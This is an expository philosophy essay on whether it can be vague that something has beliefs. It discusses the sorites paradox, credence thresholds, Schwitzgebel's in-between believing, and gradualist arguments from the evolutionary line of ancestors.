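# Can it be vague whether something has beliefs? Borderline believers and the sorites argument

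## Belief, borderline cases and the sorites argument

To believe something is to regard it as true. Ordinary examples in *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) are the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. An adult human has a vast number of beliefs like these and a pebble has none, but people disagree about newborn babies, honeybees and language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from the uncertainty over whether the word "belief" usefully describes language models.

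A *believer* is anything that has at least one belief. Long series of small changes seem to connect the clear believers with the clear non-believers. One series runs from any living person back through their ancestors to single-celled organisms, and no child in it differs much from its parent. Another runs from a fertilized egg to the adult it becomes. If one end of such a series has beliefs and the other has none, it seems that there must be a first believer, right beside something almost exactly like it that believes nothing. Many people find that hard to accept. A natural alternative is that "has beliefs" is vague, as "bald" and "heap" are. The puzzle is a version of the sorites paradox (from the Greek *soros*, a heap), which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

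### Two questions about belief

Most philosophers classify belief as a *propositional attitude*, a stance that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. If one person hopes that it will rain, another fears it and a third believes it, they have three different attitudes to the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that believing in this sense doesn't require reflection, and that only a few of a person's beliefs can be at the front of their mind at any moment.

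Whether a creature believes a particular proposition, say that there is a squirrel in the tree, is a different question from whether it believes anything at all. The first question can have a borderline answer even when the answer to the second is clearly yes. Robert Stalnaker, developing an example of Daniel Dennett's, describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what a doctor is, and who slowly comes to understand it as an adult does. Stalnaker suggests that at some point along the way, the best description is that the child "half" believes it. This doesn't make the child half a believer, because the same child clearly believes other things, such as that Daddy is in the kitchen.

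A dog barking up a tree raises the opposite difficulty. Donald Davidson doubted that the dog believes that the squirrel is in the tree, since it may not know that trees have roots and need water, and so may lack the concept that the English word "tree" expresses. He went on to deny that the dog has any beliefs. A milder conclusion is that the dog certainly believes something about what is up there, but it is unclear which proposition it believes. On this reading, the dog is clearly a believer even though every particular attribution is doubtful, so doubt about each belief does not imply doubt about whether there are any. But if it is unclear whether something is a believer, then there is no particular belief that it clearly has, since clearly having even one would make it clearly a believer.

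Most of the published dispute over whether belief is vague concerns particular beliefs. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that talk of belief is vague and that people are often on the border of believing something. Archer (2018), in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, argues that there is no such vagueness. Her thesis would also bear on whether it can be vague that a creature has beliefs at all. If it were always sharp whether a given creature believes a given proposition, it would be sharp whether the creature believes at least one. Keefe's thesis has no such direct consequence, because a person can be on the border of believing one thing while clearly believing many others.

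### "Bald" as a model

Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives Picasso as an example of someone clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo as an example of someone clearly not bald. Other men, such as Jones, fall in between, and it is hard to say whether they are bald. Even if everyone knew all there is to know about Jones's scalp, including the number, length and thickness of his hairs, the question of whether he is bald would remain as open as before.

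Jones is a *borderline case* of "bald" because the word neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to apply, and more ordinary facts about him would not settle whether it applies. A word is *vague* if it has possible borderline cases. A man is *determinately* bald if he is bald and not a borderline case.

That definition requires only that borderline cases be possible, and Wright (2006) likewise requires them "at least in principle". If every baldish man shaved his head tomorrow, there would be no borderline cases left, but "bald" would be as vague as it is today. Similarly, if zoologists found a wide gap among living animals between clear believers and clear non-believers, that would not show that "has beliefs" is precise. The creatures in between may have died out, or nobody may have built them yet.

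Baldness is also a yes-or-no property that rests on something that comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, calls this a categorical property with a graded basis. A man with enough hair is not bald, but there is no single best place to draw the line. Small steps alone do not imply vagueness, however. The numbers 3.9, 3.99 and 3.999 get closer and closer to four, but each is determinately not equal to four. The abilities behind belief come in degrees, which is therefore some reason to expect borderline believers but does not prove that they exist.

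### The sorites argument

A *sorites series* for a word is a row of cases that leads from a clear instance to a clear non-instance, with each case barely different from the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) adds that the cases should lie along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, as number of hairs does for "bald". There is no agreed dimension for belief, but a row of actual creatures will do, as long as neighbours differ only slightly in every respect that could bear on having beliefs.

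Let the row have N members. Member 1 is an adult human being. Member N is a marine bacterium of the kind Fred Dretske used as an example. Tiny magnets inside it line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide it down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to it. Dretske was willing to say that such a bacterium represents the direction of safety, but he did not credit it with full-fledged beliefs, which he thought require an integrated set of representational systems and some learning by association. The argument goes as follows.

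1. Member 1 has beliefs.
2. If member 1 has beliefs, then member 2 has beliefs.
3. If member 2 has beliefs, then member 3 has beliefs.
4. And so on, with one such premise for each neighbouring pair, up to: if member N − 1 has beliefs, then member N has beliefs.
5. Therefore, member N has beliefs.

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. This one is valid because each step uses *modus ponens*, the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together imply "Q". The first two premises imply that member 2 has beliefs. That result and the next premise imply that member 3 does, and so on down the row. A row of a million members takes 999,999 such steps. In ordinary logic the argument remains valid however many times the rule is repeated, yet it concludes that a bacterium has beliefs.

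One general premise can replace the long chain:

1. Member 1 has beliefs.
2. For every number k from 1 to N − 1, if member k has beliefs, then member k + 1 has beliefs.
3. Therefore, member N has beliefs.

The general claim in the middle is the *tolerance premise*, that one small step in the series never turns a believer into a non-believer. (Philosophers call a word *tolerant* if small differences of the relevant kind never affect whether it applies.) If B(k) means "member k has beliefs", the premises are B(1) and ∀k (B(k) → B(k + 1)), where ∀k means "for every k" and the arrow means "if … then". We get each conditional in the chain by putting k = 1, k = 2 and so on into the general premise, and then apply *modus ponens* as before.

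The same premise also works in the other direction. "If member k has beliefs, so does member k + 1" is equivalent in ordinary logic to "if member k + 1 has no beliefs, neither does member k". If we start from the fact that the bacterium has no beliefs and go back up the row, we conclude that no human being has any either. The argument doesn't depend on the word "if". Varzi notes that the Stoics already considered a version without it, in which the premise is that no member has the property while the next lacks it. That version reaches the same conclusion.

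So the tolerance premise is incompatible with the two plain facts about the ends of the row. There is also a reason to reject it before reaching the paradoxical conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, the logician George Boolos observed that such a premise implies absurd conditionals as well as plausible ones. For the word "child", it implies that if a one-day-old human being is a child, then so is a human being 36,500 days old. For belief, it implies that if a woman has beliefs, so does a bacterium.

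Rejecting the premise also creates a problem. In ordinary logic, if not every believer in the row is followed by another believer, then some believer is followed by a non-believer: ∃k (B(k) ∧ ¬B(k + 1)), "for some k, member k has beliefs and member k + 1 does not". This looks like a *sharp cutoff*, with a last believer directly next to a first non-believer (or, starting from the bacterium, a last non-believer directly next to a first believer). In a line of ancestors, the cutoff would fall between a creature with beliefs and its mother, who never had any. Theories of vagueness differ mainly over whether to accept the formula and what accepting it commits one to.

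Some philosophers define vague words as those that give rise to sorites arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is probably wrong, because if the argument contains a mistake, nobody can correctly use a vague word to make it. The paradox is then at most a symptom of vagueness. Defining vague words as those that have borderline cases avoids this problem.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and vague content

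Not every unclear case is a borderline case. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can work out his body mass index, and if that leaves her in doubt she can consult a weight-for-height chart. His case is unclear relative to one method and perhaps not to a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the name "absolute" borderline case for one that no possible method of inquiry could decide. Much of the present uncertainty about animals may be of the ordinary sort, which experiments can reduce. People can also give up too early. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no answer, and the answer is that it begins where the ribs end. Anyone who calls an insect a borderline believer is making a claim about what would remain open after the experiments, which is more than admitting that the experiments have yet to be done. (Epistemicists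 hold that vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance, but of a sort that no inquiry could remove.)

Ambiguity is easier to separate from vagueness. "Child" can mean offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant. But her intention alone cannot make "child" in the second sense literally mean "person under eighteen". "Belief" is somewhat ambiguous too. In everyday English it can suggest considered opinion or doubt, but in philosophical usage it need not suggest either. Two people who argue about whether dogs have beliefs may just be using the word differently. Starzak and Newen propose a minimal notion of belief that fits animals and develops by degrees into the beliefs that people put into words. Choosing such a notion settles which question is being discussed, but some creatures may still be borderline believers in this minimal sense.

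A borderline belief also differs from a belief *about* something vague. A man may determinately believe that Jones is bald, even though "bald" is vague. Schwitzgebel makes the parallel point about experience with the example of someone who is certainly picturing a speckled hen, but without any definite number of speckles. Conversely, a pupil halfway through learning that 17 is a prime number may be a borderline case of believing something precise. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, is explicit that her subject is the vagueness of belief as a category of mental state, not beliefs with vague contents. Being unsure is also different from having a borderline belief, since a person can be determinately 60 per cent confident of rain.

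### Vagueness about the border

Dividing a sorites series into determinate believers, borderline cases and determinate non-believers may not solve the problem, because the borderline cases also seem to lack a sharp starting point. Adding one hair does not seem to turn a determinately bald man into a borderline case, just as it does not seem to turn a bald man into one who is not bald. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called *higher-order vagueness*. If it exists, the threefold division replaces one implausible line with two, and the sorites argument can be repeated with "determinately has beliefs" in place of "has beliefs". Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Diana Raffman notes that ordinary speakers never talk of borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people seldom repeat "know"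 either ("she knows that he knows that she knows"), and that such sentences make sense even though they are confusing.

### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel sorts the possible views of which things are conscious into four, and the same division works for belief. Of any series like the one from the human being to the bacterium, someone might hold that

- everything in it has beliefs;
- nothing in it has beliefs;
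- some members have beliefs and some do not, with a sharp cutoff between them;
- some members have beliefs and some do not, with borderline cases between them.

The view that everything has beliefs is the hardest of these to take seriously. Even a permissive theory such as Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs if attributing them captures patterns in its behaviour that are otherwise hard to predict, counts a good enough chess computer as a believer but gives no reason to count a pebble. The view that nothing has beliefs does have defenders. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland have argued that the everyday conception of the mind is a false theory and that "belief" will be abandoned, as was "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Peter Unger, in his nihilist period, reached a similar conclusion from the sorites, which he took to show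 that vague words, strictly speaking, apply to nothing.

But neither extreme removes the puzzle. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who gives up the word "conscious" will still want a scientifically respectable word for what the standard examples have in common, and must then say whether *that* word has a sharp boundary. An eliminativist about belief is in the same position. Something distinguishes a person who boards up her windows before a hurricane from a bacterium drifting north, and whatever we call it, a series of small steps will connect the two.

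That leaves a sharp cutoff or borderline cases, and an epistemicist would accept both, since she thinks that even "bald" has a sharp cutoff, at some number of hairs that nobody can ever know. Schwitzgebel advises such readers to ask instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the ground state", the lowest energy level of an electron in an atom, which an electron either occupies or does not (superposition aside). Epistemicists and their opponents can both ask the same question about belief. If the line of ancestors has a first believer, did something happen in that generation that a biologist could in principle find, or is it the first believer only in the way that a man with one hair fewer than his neighbour might be the first who counts as bald?

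## An uncertain person: degrees of confidence and degrees of being a believer

Nora is 60 per cent sure that it will rain this afternoon. It would be natural to say that she "partly believes" it will rain, and then to suppose that a creature halfway along the row from human being to bacterium partly believes things in the same sense. But "partly believes" can raise four different questions about Nora:

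- How confident is she that it will rain?
- Is 60 per cent enough for her to count as believing that it will rain?
- How fully do her actions, thoughts and feelings fit the usual pattern of someone who believes that it will rain?
- Is she a believer at all?

Nora is plainly a believer. She believes that it isn't raining yet, that rain makes people wet and that her umbrella is by the door. Her confidence that it will rain could drop to 50 per cent or climb to 90 without making her more or less of a believer. Philosophers call this confidence *credence* and usually measure it from 0 to 1. A rough test of Nora's credence is the price she would think fair for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If her credence is 0.6, that price should be 60p.

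The reverse combination is also possible. Suppose an animal buried some food last week, and we know everything about its brain and behaviour, but it is still unclear whether any of its inner states are beliefs. The animal may run straight to the spot and dig for an hour, ignoring every sign that the food has gone. It is unclear whether the state guiding it is a belief, but if it is, the animal holds it with great confidence. In the same way, it can be unclear whether a stool with a tiny back is a chair, but clear that if it is, it is an uncomfortable one. Giving the animal a credence of 0.5 would therefore misdescribe it.

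### Does belief come in degrees?

Moon (2017), in *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*, accepts that confidence comes in degrees but denies that belief does. He groups belief with citizenship and pregnancy rather than with mass and height.

One of Moon's arguments that belief doesn't come in degrees is based on English usage. He claims that if an attitude comes in degrees, we can use a mass noun (the kind that goes with "much" and "little", as "energy" does) to ascribe more or less of it to one person. "Confidence", "hope", "fear" and "doubt" can all be used this way, but he argues that "belief" can't. For example, "I have little confidence that she is the one" makes sense, but "I have little belief that she is the one" doesn't. ("There is more religious belief in this century" isn't a counterexample, because it is about how many beliefs a population has.) Moon admits that this won't persuade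 people who hear the sentences differently. Scott Sturgeon, for example, sees nothing wrong with "John believes that P more than Jane does".

People also say that they believe some things more *firmly* than others. Moon replies that firmness can come in degrees without belief itself doing so, just as trees vary in height without being trees to different degrees. A belief is firm if its owner would not easily give it up, which isn't the same as being confident. In Moon's example, a man called Fred reads in a scripture that it will rain on 1 January 3000. He is only moderately confident, because he might have misread the text. Then an angel tells him that all future evidence about this will be misleading, and from that day nothing can change his mind. Fred's belief is now extremely firm, but he is still only moderately confident.

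Moon's main argument is about what it takes for a property to come in degrees. One thing can have more mass than another because there is an ordered set of specific ways of having mass, such as being 5 grams and being 25 grams. The specific ways of having a belief can't be all the degrees of confidence, because someone who is 5 per cent confident of rain doesn't believe that it will rain. If they are only the degrees above some threshold, then belief is like being a millionaire. A woman with $1,000,010 has more money than a woman with $1,000,005, but she is no more a millionaire. Moon concludes that a property that consists in having *enough* of something doesn't itself come in degrees.

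This last argument seems to sharpen the question of borderline belief without answering it. Moon also uses the example of "tall", saying that in a conversation about eleven-year-old boys it picks out "something in the neighborhood of" being 60 inches or more, and that this property doesn't come in degrees although height does. Yet "tall" is a standard example of a vague word, and some boys are borderline cases of it. So even if Moon is right that nobody can have *more* of a belief than somebody else, some people may still be borderline cases of having it. Similarly, a professor with a million beliefs is no more a believer than a toddler with a thousand, but that doesn't show that "believer" has no borderline cases.

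### How sure is sure enough?

A common view is that to believe something is to be confident enough of it. On this view, a person believes a proposition p if and only if her credence in p is at least some threshold t. If Nora's credence that it will rain is at least 0.55 but below 0.75, she believes that it will rain if t is 0.55, and doesn't if t is 0.75. It is unclear, though, why t should be 0.75 and not 0.749.

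The philosophers Roger Clarke and Dylan Dodd avoid such an arbitrary choice by setting t at 1, so that to believe is to be certain, since having no doubt differs in kind from having a little. Clarke also argues that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets may be 99.9999 per cent sure that it will lose without believing that it will, and a large enough lottery would raise the same problem for any higher threshold below 1. But the view implies that people believe almost nothing. Keefe is more confident that London is in England than that Bern is in Switzerland, so she isn't completely certain about Bern, yet she obviously believes that it is in Switzerland.

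Clarke answers that credence changes with context. While Keefe isn't taking seriously any possibility of being wrong about Bern, her credence is 1, and it falls when someone raises such a possibility. Keefe objects that there is no sharp line between the possibilities a person is taking seriously and those at the back of her mind, so the account lacks the precision that made certainty attractive. Dodd argues instead that believing is representing something as being so, and that a representation rules out the opposite, as a map that puts Amsterdam east of Paris rules out its being to the west. But someone could draw the same map as a guess, and people can trust a map to different degrees even if what it shows is all or nothing.

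The alternative is to let the threshold be vague. *On the Arbitrariness Objection to the Threshold View* (2017) defends a vague threshold against Brian Weatherson's objection that no plausible account of vagueness could support one. Suppose a credence of 0.95 in rain is clearly enough for believing that it will rain, and 0.3 is clearly not enough. In a row of 651 people whose credences fall from 0.95 to 0.3 in steps of 0.001, it is hard to accept that a single step separates those who believe it will rain from those who don't. Nora, at 0.6, may be a borderline case.

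If someone whose confidence is exactly 0.6 is a borderline believer, her confidence is still precise, just as a man can be exactly five foot eleven and borderline tall. Borderline beliefs don't have to involve middling confidence. If the range where it is unclear whether someone believes is around 0.9, a borderline believer is quite confident. That range may also depend on the stakes, since people who would happily say they believe the bank is open on Saturday often hold back when a friend's life depends on it.

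Keefe defends borderline beliefs of this kind, which she calls "vague beliefs", but she doesn't think confidence is all that matters. Whether something is a heap depends on how its grains are arranged as well as how many there are, and she thinks belief similarly has several dimensions. She borrows Schwitzgebel's example of a man who, over thirty years, forgets the surname of a college neighbour. Partway through, the name comes back to him in the right circumstances but usually doesn't. It would be odd to describe this as a slow fall in his confidence that the neighbour had that name.

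Keefe also gives up the principle that it is always rational to believe what follows from one's beliefs taken together. She does so because anyone who allows belief without certainty has to explain how a writer can reasonably believe each claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. If there are 100 independent claims and the writer is 99 per cent sure of each, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. She can therefore reasonably believe every claim and disbelieve their conjunction. Keefe compares long chains of reasoning to a sorites series, in which a few steps do no harm but many do. In her 2026 article for the Aristotelian Society, she argues that vague beliefs are pervasive and very diverse, and that recognising them helps to explain how people ought to reason.

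### Juliet

Schwitzgebel holds in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. In an example he takes from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, agree when others say so, skate warily and shudder at the thought of falling in. An exception doesn't always count against the belief. The skater may keep quiet because he would enjoy watching the others fall through. But if we could excuse every exception like this, we could credit anyone with any belief, so some people must have only part of the pattern and no excuse for the rest. Schwitzgebel says that they are *in between* believing and not believing.

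Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and well that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks round the room on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay from a black student surprises her more than an equally good one from a white student, and her bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. A simple answer may be enough for a limited purpose. Someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate can say she believes it, and a black student warning a friend off her class can say she doesn't.

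Other philosophers prefer a definite verdict. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler say that Juliet does believe in equality, because belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence, and her other reactions are mere habits and associations (Gendler calls them "aliefs"). Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a different lot, he soon walks out of the office in a different direction. Considered opinions also often resist evidence. David Hunter's position implies instead that Juliet has a racist belief, which she disowns. This verdict leaves out her best judgement of the evidence, which also seems to be part of what she believes.

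Darrell Rowbottom's proposal would make Juliet more like Nora. On his account, someone like Juliet has a degree of belief that changes with her surroundings, high in a debate and low in the classroom. But it is unclear what her degree of belief is when she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither. She can also have both reactions at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

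If Nora takes an umbrella but leaves her washing on the line, her conduct only partly fits the belief that it will rain. But it may perfectly fit being 60 per cent sure of rain, because an umbrella is little trouble to carry and the washing might well dry. No single level of confidence fits Juliet's conduct as well. Schwitzgebel says that a number often describes a person's state of mind poorly, partly because belief has many dimensions. He also thinks that other theories of belief leave room for people like Juliet. For instance, if a belief is a state with a certain role in the mind, a state may fill only some of that role. Keefe considers some of Schwitzgebel's cases more controversial than others, but the general point doesn't depend on any one of them. Like Nora, Juliet is clearly a believer, whatever we say about this particular belief.

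### Half believing that it is raining

At four o'clock Nora is standing in a mist so fine that it is unclear whether it counts as rain, and she is half inclined to say that it is raining. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks this attitude differs from the one she had at lunchtime, when she lacked information that she would get that afternoon. She can now see all there is to see, and it would be strange for her to say that it is *likely* to be raining.

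Schiffer thinks the two attitudes also combine differently. *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, by MacFarlane, illustrates this with two coins. If both are fair, we should be 0.5 confident that the first will land heads and 0.5 confident that the second will land tails, and so 0.25 confident that both will happen. But if the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and we half believe that the first is shiny and half believe that the second is old, it doesn't seem irrational to also half believe the conjunction, that the first is shiny *and* the second is old. Schiffer therefore adopts the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rules, on which "A and B" gets the lower of the two values, "A or B" gets the higher, and "not A" gets 1 minus the value of A.

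The rules have odd results. Suppose Tek is a little taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. "Tek is not tall" then also gets 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not" gets 0.4. "Tim and Tek are both tall" gets the same degree, although the first claim would make the shorter man tall and the taller man not. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between the two attitudes compelling, but thinks it lacks a worked-out set of rules. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, discusses a rival proposal by Nicholas J. J. Smith, who uses degrees of truth to cover both cases with a single kind of degree of belief.

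Schiffer also wanted to use this attitude to explain what a borderline case is. Roughly, Jones is borderline bald if someone in an ideal position to judge could have this kind of partial belief that he is bald, and have it because of her concept of baldness. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, answers with a dilemma. If the concept produces the attitude, then the concept was already vague, and the attitude is only an effect of that vagueness. If it doesn't, someone could have the attitude to any proposition. A neurological disorder might give someone this attitude to the proposition that it will snow tomorrow, but that wouldn't make snow tomorrow a borderline case. Wright doesn't think this defeats every theory of this kind, but it does seem that we can't move directly from our attitude to a case to whether it is borderline.

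One person may be 50 per cent confident that honeybees have beliefs because she hasn't read the experiments. Another may have read them all and still be torn. Both are describing their own uncertainty, which doesn't show that a honeybee is only partly a believer.

### From borderline beliefs to borderline believers

Suppose that every belief we might ascribe to a creature is a borderline case. Is the creature then a borderline believer?

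Being unsure of things does not by itself make someone a borderline believer, because uncertainty about some matters tends to bring firm beliefs about others. Suppose a woman is exactly 60 per cent confident of each of ten unrelated propositions, and it is unclear whether 60 per cent confidence is enough for belief. If her credences obey the laws of probability, her credence that at least one of the ten is true is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.9999, which is enough for belief on any plausible threshold short of certainty. Schiffer also observes that someone who is fairly sure of a thing will believe outright that it is fairly likely.

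States can fall short of belief for other reasons, for instance because they guide behaviour but hardly combine with one another in reasoning. If all of a creature's states fall short in this one way, they all count as beliefs on a lenient standard and none do on a strict one. It is then unclear whether the creature has any beliefs, and the inference holds. But it doesn't hold in general. A patch of colour may be neither clearly red nor clearly orange, and yet clearly one or the other. Similarly, it may be borderline whether the dog barking up the tree believes that there is a squirrel up there, and borderline whether it believes that there is something to chase up there, even though it has at least one of these beliefs on every reasonable way of drawing the lines. If so, the dog is clearly a believer. Łukasiewicz's rule for "or" doesn't allow this, because it makes "A or B" only half-true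 when A and B are each half-true, and that is a reason to doubt the rule.

Conversely, a borderline believer has at least one borderline belief and no clear ones. It doesn't follow that every belief is borderline for it, because it can clearly lack many beliefs. A honeybee might be a borderline believer, but it clearly doesn't believe that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. One clear belief is enough to make an ancestor of ours a clear believer. Showing that an ancestor was a borderline believer is harder, because we would have to rule out every clear belief it might have had, and also rule out that it was in the dog's position.

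## A line of ancestors: the argument from evolution

Take a woman alive today, her mother, her mother's mother, and so on back to an early organism that had no beliefs. Call that organism number 1 and the living woman number 1,000, so that each member of the line is the mother of the next. (The row in the sorites argument above ran the other way, from a human being to a bacterium.)

A thousand generations is far too few. At 25 years each, a thousand human generations cover only 25,000 years, and every woman in them would have been a person much like us. The line of descent that includes all living mammals goes back over 300 million years, according to *Dimetrodon Is Not a Dinosaur* (2009). Even at ten years to a generation, that makes 30 million mothers. The earliest organisms also had no mothers in the ordinary sense, because they reproduced by dividing. But 1,000 is easy to work with, and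 the number doesn't affect the argument as long as neighbours in the line differ as little as a real mother and daughter do. We should also compare the ancestors as healthy adults, since most of them began life as a single cell.

### Every mammal has a mammal for a mother

The philosopher David Sanford published a puzzle about lines like this one in 1975, and Dennett has used versions of it in several books. Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett’s prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, gives the argument in roughly this form:

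1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. The number of mammals that have ever lived is finite.
3. If there has been even one mammal, then by the first premise there have been infinitely many, which contradicts the second.
4. Therefore, there have never been any mammals.

If we replace "mammal" with "believer", the same reasoning implies that nothing has ever had beliefs. A believer is so similar to her mother that it seems her mother must have had beliefs too, and so must her grandmother, and so on, but there have been only finitely many believers on Earth.

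Gustafsson classifies the argument as a sorites because it goes from one mammal to infinitely many through a long series of small steps. People who use vagueness to answer the sorites usually reject the first premise, though he notes that Aristotle rejects the second. The facts about mammals are not in dispute. Vallicella summarises them in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, saying that mammals evolved gradually from earlier animals, through a group called the therapsids, with no "Prime Mammal" and no infinite regress.

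Dennett's own target was an argument about free will. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything I do, and neither is up to me, so nothing I do is up to me. Dennett replies that a choice can be up to me because its "parents", my recent choices, were up to me, and so on for some way back but not forever. Gustafsson objects that the argument from determinism is not a sorites, because the distant past and the laws together imply today's choice directly, without going through the events in between. By this test, the argument about the line of ancestors is a sorites. The fact that number 1 has no beliefs doesn't by itself imply that number 1,000 has none, and we can only get from one to the other through the 999 steps.

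"Mammal", unlike "believer", can be defined by descent. Hair, milk and a single bone in the lower jaw help us recognise mammals, but a short note in Inference (2016), a science review, defines them as the descendants of the most recent common ancestor of all mammals. If that definition picks out a particular ancestor, then the line has a first mammal, even if her mother was just as hairy and gave just as much milk. A definition by descent couldn't settle whether something has beliefs, because whether an octopus has beliefs, for example, depends on what goes on in the octopus.

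### "Sort of" believing

In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), Dennett recommends describing the early stages with the word "sorta". He begins with computers. A computer's central processor doesn't know what arithmetic is, but it reliably adds two numbers when a program calls for it, so it "sorta" understands addition. Engineers can then treat it as a part that understands addition when they build the next level of the machine. Several levels up, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Dennett thinks that evolution built minds in a similar way, out of parts that each did a simple job well enough for something more complicated to rely on them. Before there were mammals there were sorta mammals, and he is willing to speak of "sorta beliefs" in anything from a bacterium to an astronomer, just as he says that he himself sorta understands "E = mc²".

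Something can sort of believe without being a borderline believer. Dennett says outright that the processor doesn't really understand addition. A cardboard box can serve as a sort of table at a picnic, though it is clearly not a table, whereas a wide, low bench may be a borderline table. Similarly, number 1 in the line may have had some inner state that did a little of what beliefs do. Dennett could say that number 1 sort of believed there was food nearby, but it was still clearly a non-believer. Calling number 600 a borderline believer means that her states did so much of what beliefs do that it is unclear whether they were beliefs.

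Dennett also denies that there is a principled line between sort of understanding and really understanding. He had said the same about species in an earlier book, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. Philosophy News quotes him as writing, about where one species ends and the next begins, that there are "no secret facts that could tell us which choice is right". Biology alone doesn't establish this, because an epistemicist can accept everything biologists say about the ancestors and still think there is a line that nobody can find.

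Some of Dennett's opponents hold that a person either believes that snow is white or doesn't, and that nothing counts as approximately believing it. He replies that this makes the mind an insoluble mystery, entirely unlike anything in material mechanisms. But a material thing can have an all-or-nothing property. Chimpanzees have 48 chromosomes and human beings normally have 46, because two chromosomes fused somewhere in our ancestry. So some member of our line was the first to have fewer than 48. Richard Dawkins, writing for Edge, argues that a habit of thinking in sharp kinds, which he calls "the tyranny of the discontinuous mind", makes it hard to see that rabbits could have had ancestors that weren't rabbits. He may be right about rabbits, but the chromosome example shows that some things that evolved have a sharp beginning.

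### The argument step by step

The gradualist argument about belief has three premises:

1. Whether a creature has beliefs depends on abilities that come in degrees, such as how much it remembers and how flexibly it uses what it has learned.
2. From number 1 to number 1,000, these abilities changed by small steps.
3. No step was large enough to make the difference between having no beliefs and having some.
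4. Therefore, some of the ancestors were borderline believers.

Many theories of belief support the first premise. On Schwitzgebel's account, for example, belief consists of many dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes from this that a being with some but not all of them is a borderline believer. One or two would presumably be too few. Other theories put the border elsewhere. According to pure interpretationism, a thing has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them, and on some versions even a thermometer might qualify. Number 1 would then probably be a believer too, and the line of ancestors would have to start with something simpler.

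*Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* quotes Darwin in support of the second premise: the mental difference between human beings and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) points out that evolution probably goes faster at some times than at others, but that complex new traits do not "jump into existence as wholes". He is writing about experience, but he discusses the evolution of sensing, nervous systems and behaviour, which believing presumably depends on too.

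The third premise is the difficult one, because it can be understood in two ways. On one reading, no non-believer in the line ever had a daughter who was a believer. This is the tolerance premise again, starting from the bacterial end of the line, and it would imply that the living woman has no beliefs either.

The premise can also mean something weaker, that no ancestor who *determinately* lacked beliefs was the mother of one who *determinately* had them. This is enough to show that at least one ancestor was a borderline case. If none were, each of the 1,000 would either determinately have beliefs or determinately lack them. Since number 1 lacks them and number 1,000 has them, somewhere in the line a mother who determinately lacked beliefs would have a daughter who determinately had them, which the weaker premise rules out. Unlike the tolerance premise, the weaker premise doesn't imply that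 the living woman has no beliefs, because it allows a borderline mother to have a daughter who determinately has beliefs.

### Could one small step be enough?

The first two premises don't support the weaker version of the third by themselves, because a property can have a graded basis and still be sharp. Suppose a teacher adds up the marks from many short tests and gives a prize to any pupil whose total is over 100. The total grows one mark at a time, but a pupil with 100 marks determinately gets no prize and a pupil with 101 determinately gets one.

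The prize has a sharp cutoff because the teacher's rule contains a number. Nobody has given "has beliefs" a rule like that. If number 611 remembers where food is for 40 minutes and her daughter remembers for 41, and they are otherwise alike, it would be very odd to say that the mother clearly had no beliefs and the daughter clearly had some. Nothing in how people use the word, or in what they use it for, seems able to make one minute matter so much. This is the best reason for accepting the weaker premise, and it rests on a judgement about the concept of belief that biology could not replace.

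But a sharp line doesn't always need a rule, because small causes can have large effects. Suppose there are two groups of 500 nerve cells, with connections inside each group but none between them. A signal that starts in one cell can reach 499 others. If a single two-way connection is added between the groups, the signal can reach 999. If believing required an animal to bring together what it sees and what it remembers, a mutation that first connected the two might seem to produce a believer in one generation. Godfrey-Smith accepts that, for experience, a sudden physical change of this general kind is possible in principle, like a phase transition such as the freezing of water.

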